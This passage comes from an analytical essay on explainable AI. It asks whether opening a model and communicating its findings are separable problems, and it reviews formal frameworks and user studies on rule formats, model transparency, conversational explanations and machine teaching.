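where *I*, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. According to *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to the subject, it is enough that *P* is independent of *M* once *F* is known. Suppose an auditor thinks that any of four features is equally likely to be the network's main reason for refusing people. That is 2 bits of uncertainty. If stage 1 narrows the candidates to two, 1 bit remains, and no choice of words or charts can remove it. A presentation that names a single feature is guessing.

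The limit applies only while the presenter has no other source of information. A presenter who queries the model again can learn more about it, but is then repeating stage 1. A presenter can also add knowledge of the subject. *TIP* (Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a malware-detection network that relied mainly on whether the comments in the code were grammatical. This makes sense once one knows that people who write malware have little reason to make it readable, but that fact is about malware writers and adds no information about the network. Similarly, the fact that tetracycline stains children's growing teeth can justify a medical program's rule against giving it to them, even if the program never used that fact. Knowledge of the subject can support a guess about the model if one assumes that the model has learned a real pattern, but an auditor is usually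 trying to find out whether it has.

What people learn from a presentation also depends on what they already know. In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) analyse a conversation in which a woman returns from Rome with a tan and a friend asks why. The friend knows that either a stay in sunny Rome or a tanning salon would explain it. Five combinations of Rome, sun and salon are consistent with the tan. "Because I was in Rome" is true in only two of them, and it was sunny in both, so the friend learns that it was sunny although she never mentioned the weather. If he already knew that it had rained in Rome all week, her answer would puzzle him. On this account, the truth of an answer depends on what caused what, while its usefulness depends on the listener. This again supports the view that the two problems are separable in concept.

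Stage 2 can be useful even though, by the data-processing inequality, a presentation can at best preserve the information in the findings. The inequality concerns mutual information, which includes everything that an observer with unlimited computing power could extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) considers an observer who can use only certain prediction methods, and measures how much a piece of data improves that observer's best prediction. By this measure, processing can create information. An observer with unlimited computing power could extract as much from an encrypted message as from the plain text, but human readers can predict almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it. Much the same is true of the printed weights of the bank's small network. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Kolter and Wilson, 2026) develops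 a related measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, and shows that it can depend on the order of the data. The paper is about learning programs, but its result suggests that rearranging the same findings could also matter to people.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply similar reasoning to decisions. They prove that an explanation computed only from a case's features and the model's prediction can't improve the decisions of an ideal agent who already has both and knows how features, predictions and outcomes are related. No loan officer has that knowledge. Such explanations can therefore help only people who fall short of the ideal, by drawing their attention to things they could in principle have worked out.

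This lets us measure the two stages separately, by calculating how well an ideal agent would do with the explanation alone and then testing how well people do. Guo and colleagues trained two networks, only one of them on data that included toxic comments. They then gave a language model, standing in for human judges, a list of a network's internal features and asked which kind of network it described. An ideal agent would gain nothing from features beyond the three most important. The simulated judge's accuracy improved by only 2 percentage points with three features and 4 with five, well short of what was possible. The features contained nearly all the information needed, so in this case the weak point was stage 2.

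Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with the help of a model. Highlighting the words an attribution method picked out raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by about 7, and the margins of error overlapped. Random highlights carry no information about the model, so at least some of an explanation's benefit can come from something else, perhaps more careful reading. A team that judged its explanations only by whether decisions improved could easily conclude, wrongly, that it had opened the model.

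### Definitions that include the user

Three years before his two-stage proposal, Dhurandhar had co-written a definition that combines the stages. Dhurandhar and colleagues call a procedure δ-interpretable relative to a target if the information it conveys reduces the target's error enough:

error afterwards ≤ δ × error before.

The target can be a person or a simple model, but a simple model must stay in its class, so a linear model must remain linear. A δ of 0 means all errors disappear, a δ of 1 means improvement is not guaranteed, and a δ above 1 allows for harm. The paper compares this to parents who judge a teacher by how their child does on the same task before and after the lesson.

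One of its examples uses a study in which 47 students judged whether patients had a certain disease. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. With a decision set, a collection of independent if-then rules, the students got 97% right, so δ is 0.03/0.50 = 0.06. With a decision list, whose rules apply in order, they got 82% right, so δ is 0.36. In another example, an engineer at a chip factory saw a short rule list, then found and fixed a problem with some gas flows. The share of wafers within specification rose from 80% to 81%, so δ is 0.95. The tasks and starting points differed too much for these values to show that the students' rules were easier to understand than the engineer's.

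*A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures* (2017), a shorter version of the same work, argues that without the requirement of improvement, anything one can describe would count as an explanation of everything else. But improvement doesn't guarantee that an explanation describes the model. Someone who ignored the bank's network and taught loan officers about credit risk might achieve an excellent δ. Dhurandhar and colleagues also allow agreement with experts' existing beliefs as a measure of improvement, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Their definition is useful for comparing finished explanations on the same task, but a poor score doesn't show whether the problem was in opening the model or in communicating the result.

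Dhurandhar and colleagues' experiments bear more directly on separability in design. They trained five networks of different sizes to read handwritten digits and used each as a teacher for a much smaller network with about 8,000 parameters. The teacher's confidence in each training example determined how much weight the student gave it. The largest teacher, with about 1.2 million parameters, was the most accurate, but it reduced the student's error by only 2% of its original value. The best teacher, which had about 50,000 parameters and was the fourth most accurate, reduced it by 5%. The largest network assigned almost full confidence to 98% of the examples, so its confidence scores barely indicated which ones were difficult. A team that chose the most accurate network first would therefore have chosen a worse teacher. The difference is small, though, and Dhurandhar and colleagues acknowledge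 that another way of extracting information might have favoured the largest network.

Results on real data offer some support for detours that use the same weighting method. At a chip factory where the engineer preferred decision trees, using a neural network's confidence to weight the examples raised a tree's accuracy from 74.3% to 77.1%. The network reached 91.2%. On the home-equity loan data, a similar detour raised a tree's accuracy only from 71.1% to 71.6%. Both gains are in predicting the true outcome, not in reproducing the complex model, so they don't show that the trees became better explanations of it.

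Another formal framework, the explanation game, separates the two kinds of error. Alice wants to know why a black box gave a particular output, and Bob helps her by querying it. She tells him which other outcome she had in mind, what level of detail she wants, what she might do with the answer and how much she would value the possible results. Bob recasts the inputs in terms that suit her and fits a simple model to the black box, usually near her case. She then asks him what would have happened under other circumstances until she can answer such questions herself. The game measures an explanation's accuracy by how well Bob's model matches the black box, and its simplicity by how well Alice's own predictions match Bob's model. Simplicity therefore depends on her comprehension rather than on the number of rules.

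The third criterion, relevance, is the expected value of the best action Alice can take given what she has learned. In the game's example, a bank lends to anyone who is white or wealthy. Alice is black and poor, and the bank tells her that it refused her because of her finances. An explanation citing her race would be equally accurate and simple, but only that one would give her a reason to sue. A stage 1 team that didn't know what Alice might do would have no grounds for preferring one explanation to the other.

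Treating the two errors separately allows some division of labour. If both are measured as shares of the same cases, the share in which Alice mispredicts the black box is at most their sum. This limit is 2% + 45% = 47% for the bank's account A and 5% + 10% = 15% for account B. Separate teams could each reduce one error and be sure of lowering the limit, provided that neither made the other's error worse. Minimising the first error without regard to the second does not guarantee a lower limit.

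The game's designers also show that, under certain conditions, the players will almost surely arrive at a set of explanations, none of which can be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. The families of models must not be too flexible, each what-if question must have a unique answer, and Alice must be perfectly rational. Even then, every explanation in the set might fall short of what she needs. The designers answer the objection that these conditions are idealised by saying that "Alice" can be a team of people and software. This makes her rationality more believable but leaves open whether an individual applicant would understand the explanations.

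The guarantee also assumes that Bob has already found a suitable way to recast the inputs. There are 2²³ (about 8.4 million) ways just to choose which of the 23 features in the home-equity data to include, and each additional feature doubles that number. Bob can search efficiently only if something narrows the options, which in the game is his knowledge of what Alice cares about.

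## Experiments that change only the presentation

Researchers can test whether communicating a result is a problem in its own right by keeping an explanation's content fixed, changing its form, and measuring what people understand. Munduku and Negre (2026) ran an unusually strict version of this test in *Learning from How Users Interpret*, changing only the order of six sentences. They showed 122 people recommendations for a film, an exhibition, a cooking workshop and a concert. Each came with six sentences, about the price, the journey, what the event offered, what to expect there, availability and the terms of use.

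Munduku and Negre based each reader's personal order on that person's earlier written interpretations of four other offers, including a mobile-phone plan and a home-cleaning service. A program estimated how prominent each kind of information was in the person's writing and sorted the new sentences accordingly, so someone who had dwelt on prices would read about the price first. It then moved one sentence, if necessary, to bring together the two topics the person had most often mentioned together, which changed only 28 of the 122 orders. For comparison, everyone also read one explanation in another participant's personal order, one in an order based on the average habits of the other 121 people, and one in an order that a language model chose after seeing the reader's profile and the sentences.

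The text disappeared once people had finished reading. They said whether they would accept the recommendation, then answered two multiple-choice questions, one about a single fact and one that required combining at least two pieces of information.

| Order of the sentences | Correct answers | Agreed that they had understood | Would accept the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's own | 86.5% | 63.1% | 39.3% |
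| Another participant's | 66.0% | 32.8% | 41.0% |
| Average of the others | 63.9% | 34.4% | 45.9% |
| Language model's | 73.0% | 44.3% | 45.9% |

The odds of a correct answer were 2.7 to 4.2 times as high with the reader's own order as with the alternatives. Each of these differences is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences in acceptance could easily be. People understood the offer better without becoming more willing to take it, so a company that judged its explanations by how many recommendations customers accepted would have missed the improvement.

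The size of the effect is surprising. The six sentences came to about 75 words, and people in every condition typically kept them on screen for around 40 seconds. Everyone also got the same questions, so it isn't obvious why starting with a reader's favourite topics should help them answer. People may follow a text more easily when it matches the order in which they would think about the subject, but Munduku and Negre didn't test this. The advantage also disappeared for the concert, where the language model's order did slightly better (78.3% against 73.4%). Because people couldn't look back at the text, the questions tested their memory as well as their comprehension. Somebody should repeat the experiment before designers rely on it.

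The content stayed fixed, down to the wording and the typeface. But the sentences described the events, and none explained why a system had recommended the concert, so writing them didn't require opening a model. The experiment supports separability in concept, because presentation had a large effect of its own. It also gives some support to separability in design, because Munduku and Negre settled the sentences first and still gained about 20 percentage points by choosing the order afterwards. They didn't look for a better set of sentences, so the experiment doesn't show how much searching for sentences and order together would have added.

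The result also does not carry over to every kind of content. A personal order helped with six plain sentences, but it would hardly help a loan applicant with the 5,761 weights of the bank's network. Answers in this experiment were scored as correct if they agreed with the text, so a reader who repeated a wrong price from the text would have scored a point. The bank's letter about an income that its rule never uses could pass the same test, so someone also has to check the explanation against the model.

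### Finding mistakes in a model's reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning step by step before answering, and readers have to check it. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better layout makes checking easier. They gave each of 125 undergraduates at two US universities ten solutions to school arithmetic problems. Nine of the ten contained a planted mistake, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a confused unit. The students had to decide whether each solution was correct and, if not, identify the faulty step.

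Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned each student to one of four formats. One was ordinary text, and another divided the text into steps that the student could move through with buttons. A third presented the solution as simplified program code. The fourth presented it as a diagram, with quantities as nodes and the operations between them as connecting lines.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Average time per solution |
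|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Step-by-step text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Program code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Students using each of the three interactive formats were significantly more accurate than those reading ordinary text, both at judging whether a solution was correct and at identifying the faulty step. The judgments of correctness are weak evidence by themselves, because a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any of the groups. The results for identifying the faulty step are more convincing, because the solutions had four to seven steps and a student who guessed would usually have picked the wrong one.

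The evidence on time is much weaker. The diagram saved about 7 seconds compared with ordinary text, but times varied so widely (standard deviation around 40 seconds) that no two formats differed significantly. Zhou and colleagues also report an identical overall test statistic for verdicts, faulty steps and time, which is probably a copying error.

To keep the content fixed, a language model first recorded the facts, steps and calculations of each solution in a standard form, and a second stage put this record into a template for each format. But only the interactive versions listed the key quantities from the problem, gave each quantity its own colour, and kept the problem visible beside the solution. The list saved students the work of finding the quantities, but it added no information in the sense of the data-processing inequality, because a careful reader could have found everything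 on it in the problem. The interactive formats didn't differ significantly from one another, so these shared features may account for most of the gain, and the experiment doesn't establish that a diagram is better than text.

The procedure resembles Dhurandhar's two stages because it settles the steps before choosing how to show them. On that reading, the later stage raised the rate at which students found the faulty step by 13 to 19 percentage points. However, the students were checking the arithmetic in an argument for the answer, so they could have found every mistake without learning anything about how a language model works out its answers.

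### When an easier conversation makes decisions worse

Better presentation can also do harm. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) describes an experiment in which 306 people judged ten loan applications with the help of a model that was right about seven of them. People first decided alone whether each applicant was creditworthy, using 11 features such as income and credit history. They then saw the model's prediction and could change their minds.

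One group saw only the prediction. The others could also consult five kinds of explanation: the general effect of a feature, SHAP attributions, the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, the prediction for an altered application, and a path through a decision tree. A dashboard showed these under separate tabs. A menu chat let people get them by choosing from prepared questions, and a coaching chat also compared the explanations with the features the person had relied on. A chat that used the language model GPT-4 let people ask questions in their own words.

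| Explanations | Kept a correct answer when the model was wrong | Switched to the correct answer when the model was right | Final accuracy | Average time for the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 35% | 62% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Menu chat | 23% | 60% | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Coaching chat | 26% | 52% | 64% | 45 minutes |
| GPT-4 chat | 11% | 48% | 63% | 62 minutes |

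Without explanations, people who had been right when the model was wrong kept their answer 57% of the time on average. That fell to 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the GPT-4 chat. All three differences between these groups are statistically significant. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group was less accurate than the model alone.

In their abstract, He and colleagues say that the conversational interface led to better understanding than the dashboard, but their tests don't support this. People who used the dashboard did not rate their understanding significantly differently from people who used the menu or coaching chats. He and colleagues also compared each person's choice of the three most important features with the SHAP ranking, and the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than every other group that had explanations.

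This measure of comprehension is imperfect. People named the features that had influenced their own decisions, so someone who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would have scored badly. But disagreement can't easily explain why the GPT-4 group's reasons matched the model's less closely, because people in that group agreed with the model in 89% of their final decisions.

He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something in more detail than they do. In line with this, people across the study who rated their own understanding higher were also more likely to abandon a correct answer. The correlation doesn't prove that the feeling of understanding caused the mistakes, since people inclined to trust machines might both rate the explanations highly and follow the advice.

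Every interface offered the same five methods, but the content still varied because people chose which explanations to open. In the chats, they had to view at least two kinds, and GPT-4 added its own wording. He and colleagues also recruited the GPT-4 group later, as a follow-up. The differences between interfaces may therefore come partly from what people read, how long they spent on it, or who took part.

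These explanations may also have been of little use in any interface. They described why the model made a prediction, and those reasons can be clear even when the prediction is wrong. He and colleagues had chosen the applications so that the model was highly confident in two of its three mistakes, and even a prominent display of its confidence would therefore have given people little warning. To make better decisions, people probably needed different information, such as which kinds of applicant the model tends to be wrong about. Somebody would have had to extract that from the model's record before any interface could present it.

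### Tables, trees and rules

Earlier experiments looked for the form that suits readers in general. The same rule can take several forms. Suppose a bank refuses people who have high balances and also either a recent inquiry or late payments. As a decision table, the rule is:

| Balances | Recent inquiry | Late payments | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Either | Either | Approve |
| High | Yes | Either | Refuse |
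| High | No | Yes | Refuse |
| High | No | No | Approve |

The bank could also draw the rule as a tree of yes-or-no questions, or write it as a score with 2 points for high balances, 1 for a recent inquiry and 1 for late payments, and refuse anyone with 3 or more. Every version gives the same decision for every applicant. The table shows at a glance that low balances guarantee approval. With the score, the reader has to add up the other points to see that they never reach 3.

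*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared tables, trees, ordinary if-then rules and "oblique" rules, whose conditions are weighted sums like the bank's score. Inexperienced users solved a set of problems with each form. They were significantly more accurate, faster and more confident with tables, and preferred them.

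Tables, trees and ordinary rules can all express the same decisions. Weighted sums can too if every feature is yes-or-no, as in the bank's rule. But if the features are quantities such as income and debt, a finite table usually can't reproduce a weighted sum exactly. So the comparison with oblique rules may have changed the decisions as well as their presentation.

Tables aren't always the best format, either. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes one experiment in which people simulated investment strategies better with trees than with tables, and another in which structured text worked better than both when people had to identify specific conditions. A presenter therefore needs to know what readers will do with the rule. The person who extracted the rule can leave the choice of format until later, as long as the rule can be written in all three.

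Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, studied variations of only one form of explanation, sets of if-then rules. They wrote rules about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people online, but most failed the practice questions, and only 367 remained in the analysis. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or work out whether a change in the alien's circumstances would alter it.

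One comparison kept the logic fixed. Suppose several rules apply to aliens who are "grumpy or tired". The writer can repeat that phrase in each rule, or define such aliens as "irritable" and use that word instead. People answered about 13 seconds faster in the medical setting and 8 seconds faster in the food setting when the rules repeated the phrase, although programmers would normally define the word. Lage and colleagues suggest that repeating the phrase saved readers from consulting one line for the definition and another for the rule.

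Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two versions. Lage and colleagues had told people to put accuracy before speed, and the rules stayed on screen, so readers who found a version awkward could take longer. People in pilot studies were much less accurate when asked to answer quickly or within a time limit. In the pilots, accuracy and speed also depended on whether the rules appeared as a list or in paragraphs, and on whether the condition came before or after the conclusion, though Lage and colleagues don't give figures for these comparisons. People in Munduku and Negre's experiment couldn't return to the text, which may be why a bad order led to fewer correct answers.

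In a later experiment, Munduku and Negre adapt the presentation to individual readers. An order based on average habits did no better than one based on a stranger's habits, so a format that does best on average may still be a poor choice for many of its users. Another later experiment, by He and colleagues, measures what people do when the model is wrong. Someone who can apply a rule perfectly may also apply it when it shouldn't be trusted, and tests of how well people read rules can't detect this.

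Lage and colleagues also varied the content, which gives a rough idea of how much presentation can achieve. Each additional concept like "grumpy or tired" that readers had to work out added about 6 seconds to an answer. Reducing five concepts to one would save about 24 seconds, compared with the 8 to 13 seconds that people saved when the rules repeated the phrases. But if a model uses five concepts, a presenter can't leave out four without making the explanation less faithful.

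## Experiments that change how open the model is

Other experiments keep a model's predictions fixed and vary how much of its workings people can see. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four such experiments, in which a total of 3,800 people priced apartments on New York's Upper West Side with a model's help. Everybody saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its number of bathrooms, floor area and distance to the subway. Some people had a linear model that used two of these facts, and others had one that used all eight. Within each group, some saw the model's weights and the rest saw only its predictions. The two models were almost equally accurate, and their rounded predictions agreed on nearly every apartment in the test.

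The smaller model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000,

so anyone who could see it could work out its predictions with a little arithmetic. The larger model kept these three numbers and added six more weights.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated what the apartment had sold for. A comparison group had no model.

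### Predicting the model, following it and correcting it

People who could see the two-feature model's weights were the best at guessing its predictions, while people who could see all eight weights did worse on average than people who saw none. So whether seeing the weights helped depended on how many there were. The same pattern appeared in the second experiment, which scaled the prices down to typical US levels.

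This counts against separability in design. A team choosing between the two models on accuracy alone would have had almost no reason to prefer the smaller one. If it had picked the larger one, showing people the weights afterwards would have made the model harder to predict, and hiding them would still have given worse results than the small model with visible weights.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also expected people to follow a small, visible model more closely than a large, hidden one. That would have been useful, because the models were more accurate than the people using them. There was no significant difference. The third experiment tested this in another way by asking people to price all the apartments before they had heard of any model, and then measuring how far they moved towards its prediction:

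weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who first said $1.0 million, saw a prediction of $1.4 million and settled on $1.2 million would score 0.5. Again, people gave the small, visible model about as much weight as the large, hidden one.

The most surprising results concern the model's mistakes. One test apartment was made up, with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model values it at $1,516,000, but would value it at $816,000 with one bathroom. Few buyers would pay $700,000 for two spare bathrooms, so people should estimate well below the model's price. People who could see the model's weights did this less than people who couldn't.

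| Experiment | People | Main change | Effect of visible weights on correcting this price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Corrected it less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down | Corrected it less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own prices first | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning | Corrected it less without the warning; no significant difference with it |

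The results were less clear for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the two-feature model overpriced by $541,000. People who saw the weights did not stay significantly closer to the model's price in either of the first two experiments, but they made larger errors in estimating the true price. People who had no model estimated this apartment's price more accurately than people who had one.

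Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the visible numbers overloaded people and distracted them from the odd combination of rooms. That would explain why the harm disappeared in the third experiment, where people studied each apartment before seeing the model. It also fits the fourth, where some people read in a red message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

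"Overload" is a strong word for the fourth experiment, though, because everyone used the two-feature model, whose visible workings were only three numbers. People may also have found a high price easier to accept once they could see that it followed from a rule. The warning would have counteracted either effect, so the experiment can't distinguish them.

Because the model was open, the researchers could see that it added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, and could invent an apartment that it would misprice. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. Experts who knew what to look for could thus use the weights to find a weakness, and a short warning then helped other people allow for it. This is a small example of separability in practice, although nobody compared it with other ways of dividing the work. The weights were a distraction, or a false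 reassurance, to people who were only trying to price an apartment.

### Showing the workings and letting people experiment

People can't see a model's workings unless somebody displays them, so an experiment on openness is always partly an experiment on presentation. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, tried to vary the two separately. They built a linear model that sorted graduate school applicants into four grades, from strong reject to strong accept, and designed four interfaces to explain it to non-experts.

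Two of the interfaces showed the model's workings as a bar chart, in which the weighted contributions of 15 attributes added up to the decision. The other two showed only the attributes and the decision. Within each pair, one interface let people change an applicant's attributes and see the effect on the decision, while the other let them browse a fixed set of applicants. A control group saw only a list of the attributes.

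The 199 participants then answered 12 questions about the algorithm. Some questions concerned attributes whose names Cheng and colleagues had hidden, so that people couldn't rely on general beliefs, such as that good grades help. The average scores were:

| | Fixed applicants | Adjustable applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Workings hidden | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| Workings shown | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Control group | 4.6 | |

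If opening a model and communicating its results were fully independent, showing how the model works would add the same amount with either interface. It added 0.8 of a question in the interface with fixed applicants and 0.6 in the one with adjustable applicants, so the two benefits are nearly additive. Cheng and colleagues report an interaction of −0.54 with a standard error of 0.62, which is not statistically significant.

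Their estimate seems to use an odd baseline that pools two groups, since its score of 4.88 lies between the control group's 4.63 and the 5.18 scored by people who had hidden workings and fixed applicants. Comparing the four interfaces alone gives an interaction of only −0.23, but the margin of error is about 1.2 questions either way, which is more than the whole benefit of showing the workings. The data are therefore compatible with independence, and also with the workings being useless to anyone who can experiment with the model.

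The experiment also tests separability less directly than it seems to, because the adjustable interfaces gave people new information as well as a better presentation. Adjusting an applicant's grades and watching the decision showed them how the model behaves. People who experimented with the closed model answered about one more question correctly than those who looked at a fixed display of the open one. This supports separability in concept, since people learned a good deal about the model without seeing its workings. However, they needed to know which inputs it used and have unlimited chances to test it, and few banks give applicants both.

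Participants' ratings of their own understanding did not reliably reflect what they had learned. Adjustable interfaces raised those ratings, while showing the algorithm's workings improved participants' answers but not their ratings. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people who saw the workings became more aware of how complicated the algorithm was. None of the interfaces increased trust in it. Some participants didn't want a machine to decide who gets into university, however well they understood it.

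Showing the model's workings helped people here with 15 attributes, whereas showing eight weights made apartment prices harder to predict. The tasks may explain the difference. People using the bar chart didn't have to do the arithmetic themselves, and they answered questions about directions, comparisons and broad grades, whereas people predicting an apartment's price had to combine eight weights into a single figure. If so, the number of features people can cope with depends partly on the display, and a better display could make some large models easier to understand. But nobody has tested both displays on the same task.

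### Black boxes that come with a summary

These experiments changed what people could see of simple models. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared models that researchers usually call interpretable with ones they usually call black boxes. The first study used a system that predicted which pupils would fail their final year of school, and its 168 participants worked in education. The second used a system that predicted which houses would sell for at least $645,000, and its 168 participants worked in property.

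Each participant used one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear formula, and one black box, a random forest that combines many decision trees. Participants saw the tree or formula when using the interpretable model. When using the random forest, some also saw SHAP attributions for particular cases, and the rest saw nothing extra. Participants then had to predict the model's output for a new case and name the feature that mattered most to the model overall.

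People did not do significantly better or worse on either task with interpretable models than with black boxes. In the education study, for example, 86% of people correctly named the most important feature with an interpretable model and 92% with a black box. Participants also found the interpretable models significantly more confusing. Bell and colleagues conclude that black boxes may be as explainable to users as interpretable models, and compare this to knowing how to use a television without knowing how it produces the picture.

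This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the black boxes in the study were already partly open. Whichever model participants were given, they first saw an overview that marked how important each feature was to that model. Somebody had already extracted this information from the random forest and displayed it simply. The experiment therefore tested whether a tree, a formula or a set of attributions adds anything to a good summary. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't establish that the models were equally easy to understand. Bell and colleagues admit that their question about the most important feature confused some people, who answered for the case in front of them instead.

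The trees showed that people can draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate view of a model's workings if they don't know how to read it. In the housing study, of the 76 people who saw the tree, 30 chose one feature, 24 another and 20 a third, while 71 of the 84 who saw the linear formula agreed on a single feature. Many readers of the trees seem to have picked the feature at the top, or one at the end of a branch, even though the overview marked each feature's importance.

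Bell and colleagues also found that people who called a system confusing were worse at predicting its output, except when they were given the random forest without attributions. They take this as a sign that extra information overloaded some users, but difficulty with the task could equally have made people feel confused. Either way, the study supports the view that the two problems are separable in concept, because people could learn useful facts about a model they couldn't follow, though only because someone had partly opened it for them.

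### Can a model teach people its task?

Predicting a model differs from learning from it. In 1988, the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three increasingly strict criteria for machine learning. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it gets more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as rules. It meets the ultra-strong criterion if it also teaches those rules to people, who then perform better than they would have by studying the same data alone.

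By these standards, a typical neural network is a weak learner, and a program that learns a readable rule list is at least a strong one. The difference between strong and ultra-strong is roughly the difference between opening a model and communicating the result. Michie's scale allows for an open model that people fail to understand, but not for a closed model that teaches people well, because an ultra-strong learner must also meet the strong criterion.

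In 2018, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues published what they believed was the first test of the ultra-strong criterion in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. They invented a chemistry problem that showed students what each of two reactions turned various substances into, along with some pairs of substances that were or were not "exothermic". A learning program called Metagol had found the rule that a pair is exothermic if two reactions in a row, of either kind, turn the first substance into the second. This was the "grandparent" relation in disguise, with the two reactions in place of "mother of" and "father of".

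The 43 students had studied logic and could read the programming language in which Metagol wrote its rules. They failed to work out the relation from the examples, but could apply it correctly after reading the rules. So some ideas are hard for people to discover but easy to use once stated. The students may not have gained much insight, since one can look for two-step chains without knowing why they matter, but Michie's criterion requires only better performance.

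In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 78 students read short programs that defined family relations and answered seven questions about each. Every program was fully visible, yet some were much harder than others. The "ancestor" program is short, but its definition refers to itself. Students who correctly named the relation this program described averaged 5.8 correct answers, while those who named it wrongly averaged 3.1. The comparison doesn't show whether students recognized the relation before or after they could use the rules. Muggleton and colleagues also found that some programs were harder when codes such as "q1" replaced names such as "father", even though the logic was identical.

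### Correct rules that made people worse

Two years later, a team that included two of the same researchers found that a correct, complete explanation can leave people worse off than no explanation. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people a game in which players compete for territories on three islands. The game is noughts and crosses with a different layout, which kept people from relying on experience. A program called MIPlain had learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves, and the researchers turned these rules into written and visual explanations.

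The rules refer to pairs. A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty. To win in two moves, a player should make two pairs at once while the opponent has none, because the opponent can block only one. To win in three, the player should make exactly one pair that, once the opponent blocks it, leaves the player able to win in two.

Everyone saw practice positions with the correct answers, and half also saw the explanations. The main analysis covered 58 people who scored close to average before the training.

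| Type of position | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|
| Win in one move | No significant effect |
| Win in two moves | People chose better moves |
| Win in three moves | People chose worse moves |

Ai and colleagues explain this with what they call a cognitive window. An explanation helps if it is simple enough to learn and using it is easier than solving the problem directly. A rule for winning in one move doesn't help, because anyone can look for the winning square. The rule for winning in two moves saves people from checking every reply. The rule for three moves contains the rule for two, and people may have learned only part of it and applied that part wrongly.

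They try to put a number on how much people can learn by counting the possible programs of a given length. With four templates for building rules, at most two conditions per rule and two basic concepts, a program of *n* rules has

4ⁿ × 2³ⁿ = 32ⁿ

possible forms. That is about a thousand for two rules, a million for four and 34 billion for seven, the number needed for a win in three moves. From people's written descriptions of their strategies, Ai and colleagues infer a limit of two rules for the online participants and four for a group of students.

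Ai and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The limits come from the same participants whose results they are supposed to explain, so the limits need testing on new people. The analysis of the student group covered only nine people and found no significant harm. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect of explanations. Ai and colleagues attributed this partly to adults already knowing the game and schoolchildren being overwhelmed.

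If the theory is correct, it bears on whether the two problems can be separated in design. An earlier program, MIGO, had learned to win the same kind of game without the concept of a pair. Its rule for winning in two moves is, in effect, to choose a move after which no reply by the opponent can prevent a win. The rule is correct and short, but a player using it has to check the possible replies. Counting pairs is quicker, and MIPlain could express its rule in terms of pairs because its developers had given it the concept before it started learning. That early technical decision made a more usable explanation possible.

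It may not have been the only chance, though, because someone who understood the game could have rewritten MIGO's finished rules in terms of pairs. Ai and colleagues also suggest teaching long strategies in smaller steps, which would change the lessons but not the learned rules. They did not test MIGO's rules or the smaller steps on people, so it is unclear whether the harm came from the rules or from teaching them all at once.

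### Where the findings stand

Some of these results are firmer than others. In two large experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, a small visible model was easier to predict than a hidden one, but a larger visible one could be harder. The harm to people's ability to correct mistakes reappeared with new participants, but depended on the procedure. The claim that correct rules can make people play worse still rests mainly on data from 58 people.

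Results in the wider literature are inconsistent too. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, cites a 2024 survey of user studies by Rong and colleagues, who found that results often conflict on trust, usability, understanding and how well people perform with a model's help. The review describes one experiment in which explanations of individual predictions did not significantly improve people's performance compared with showing them only how confident the model was.

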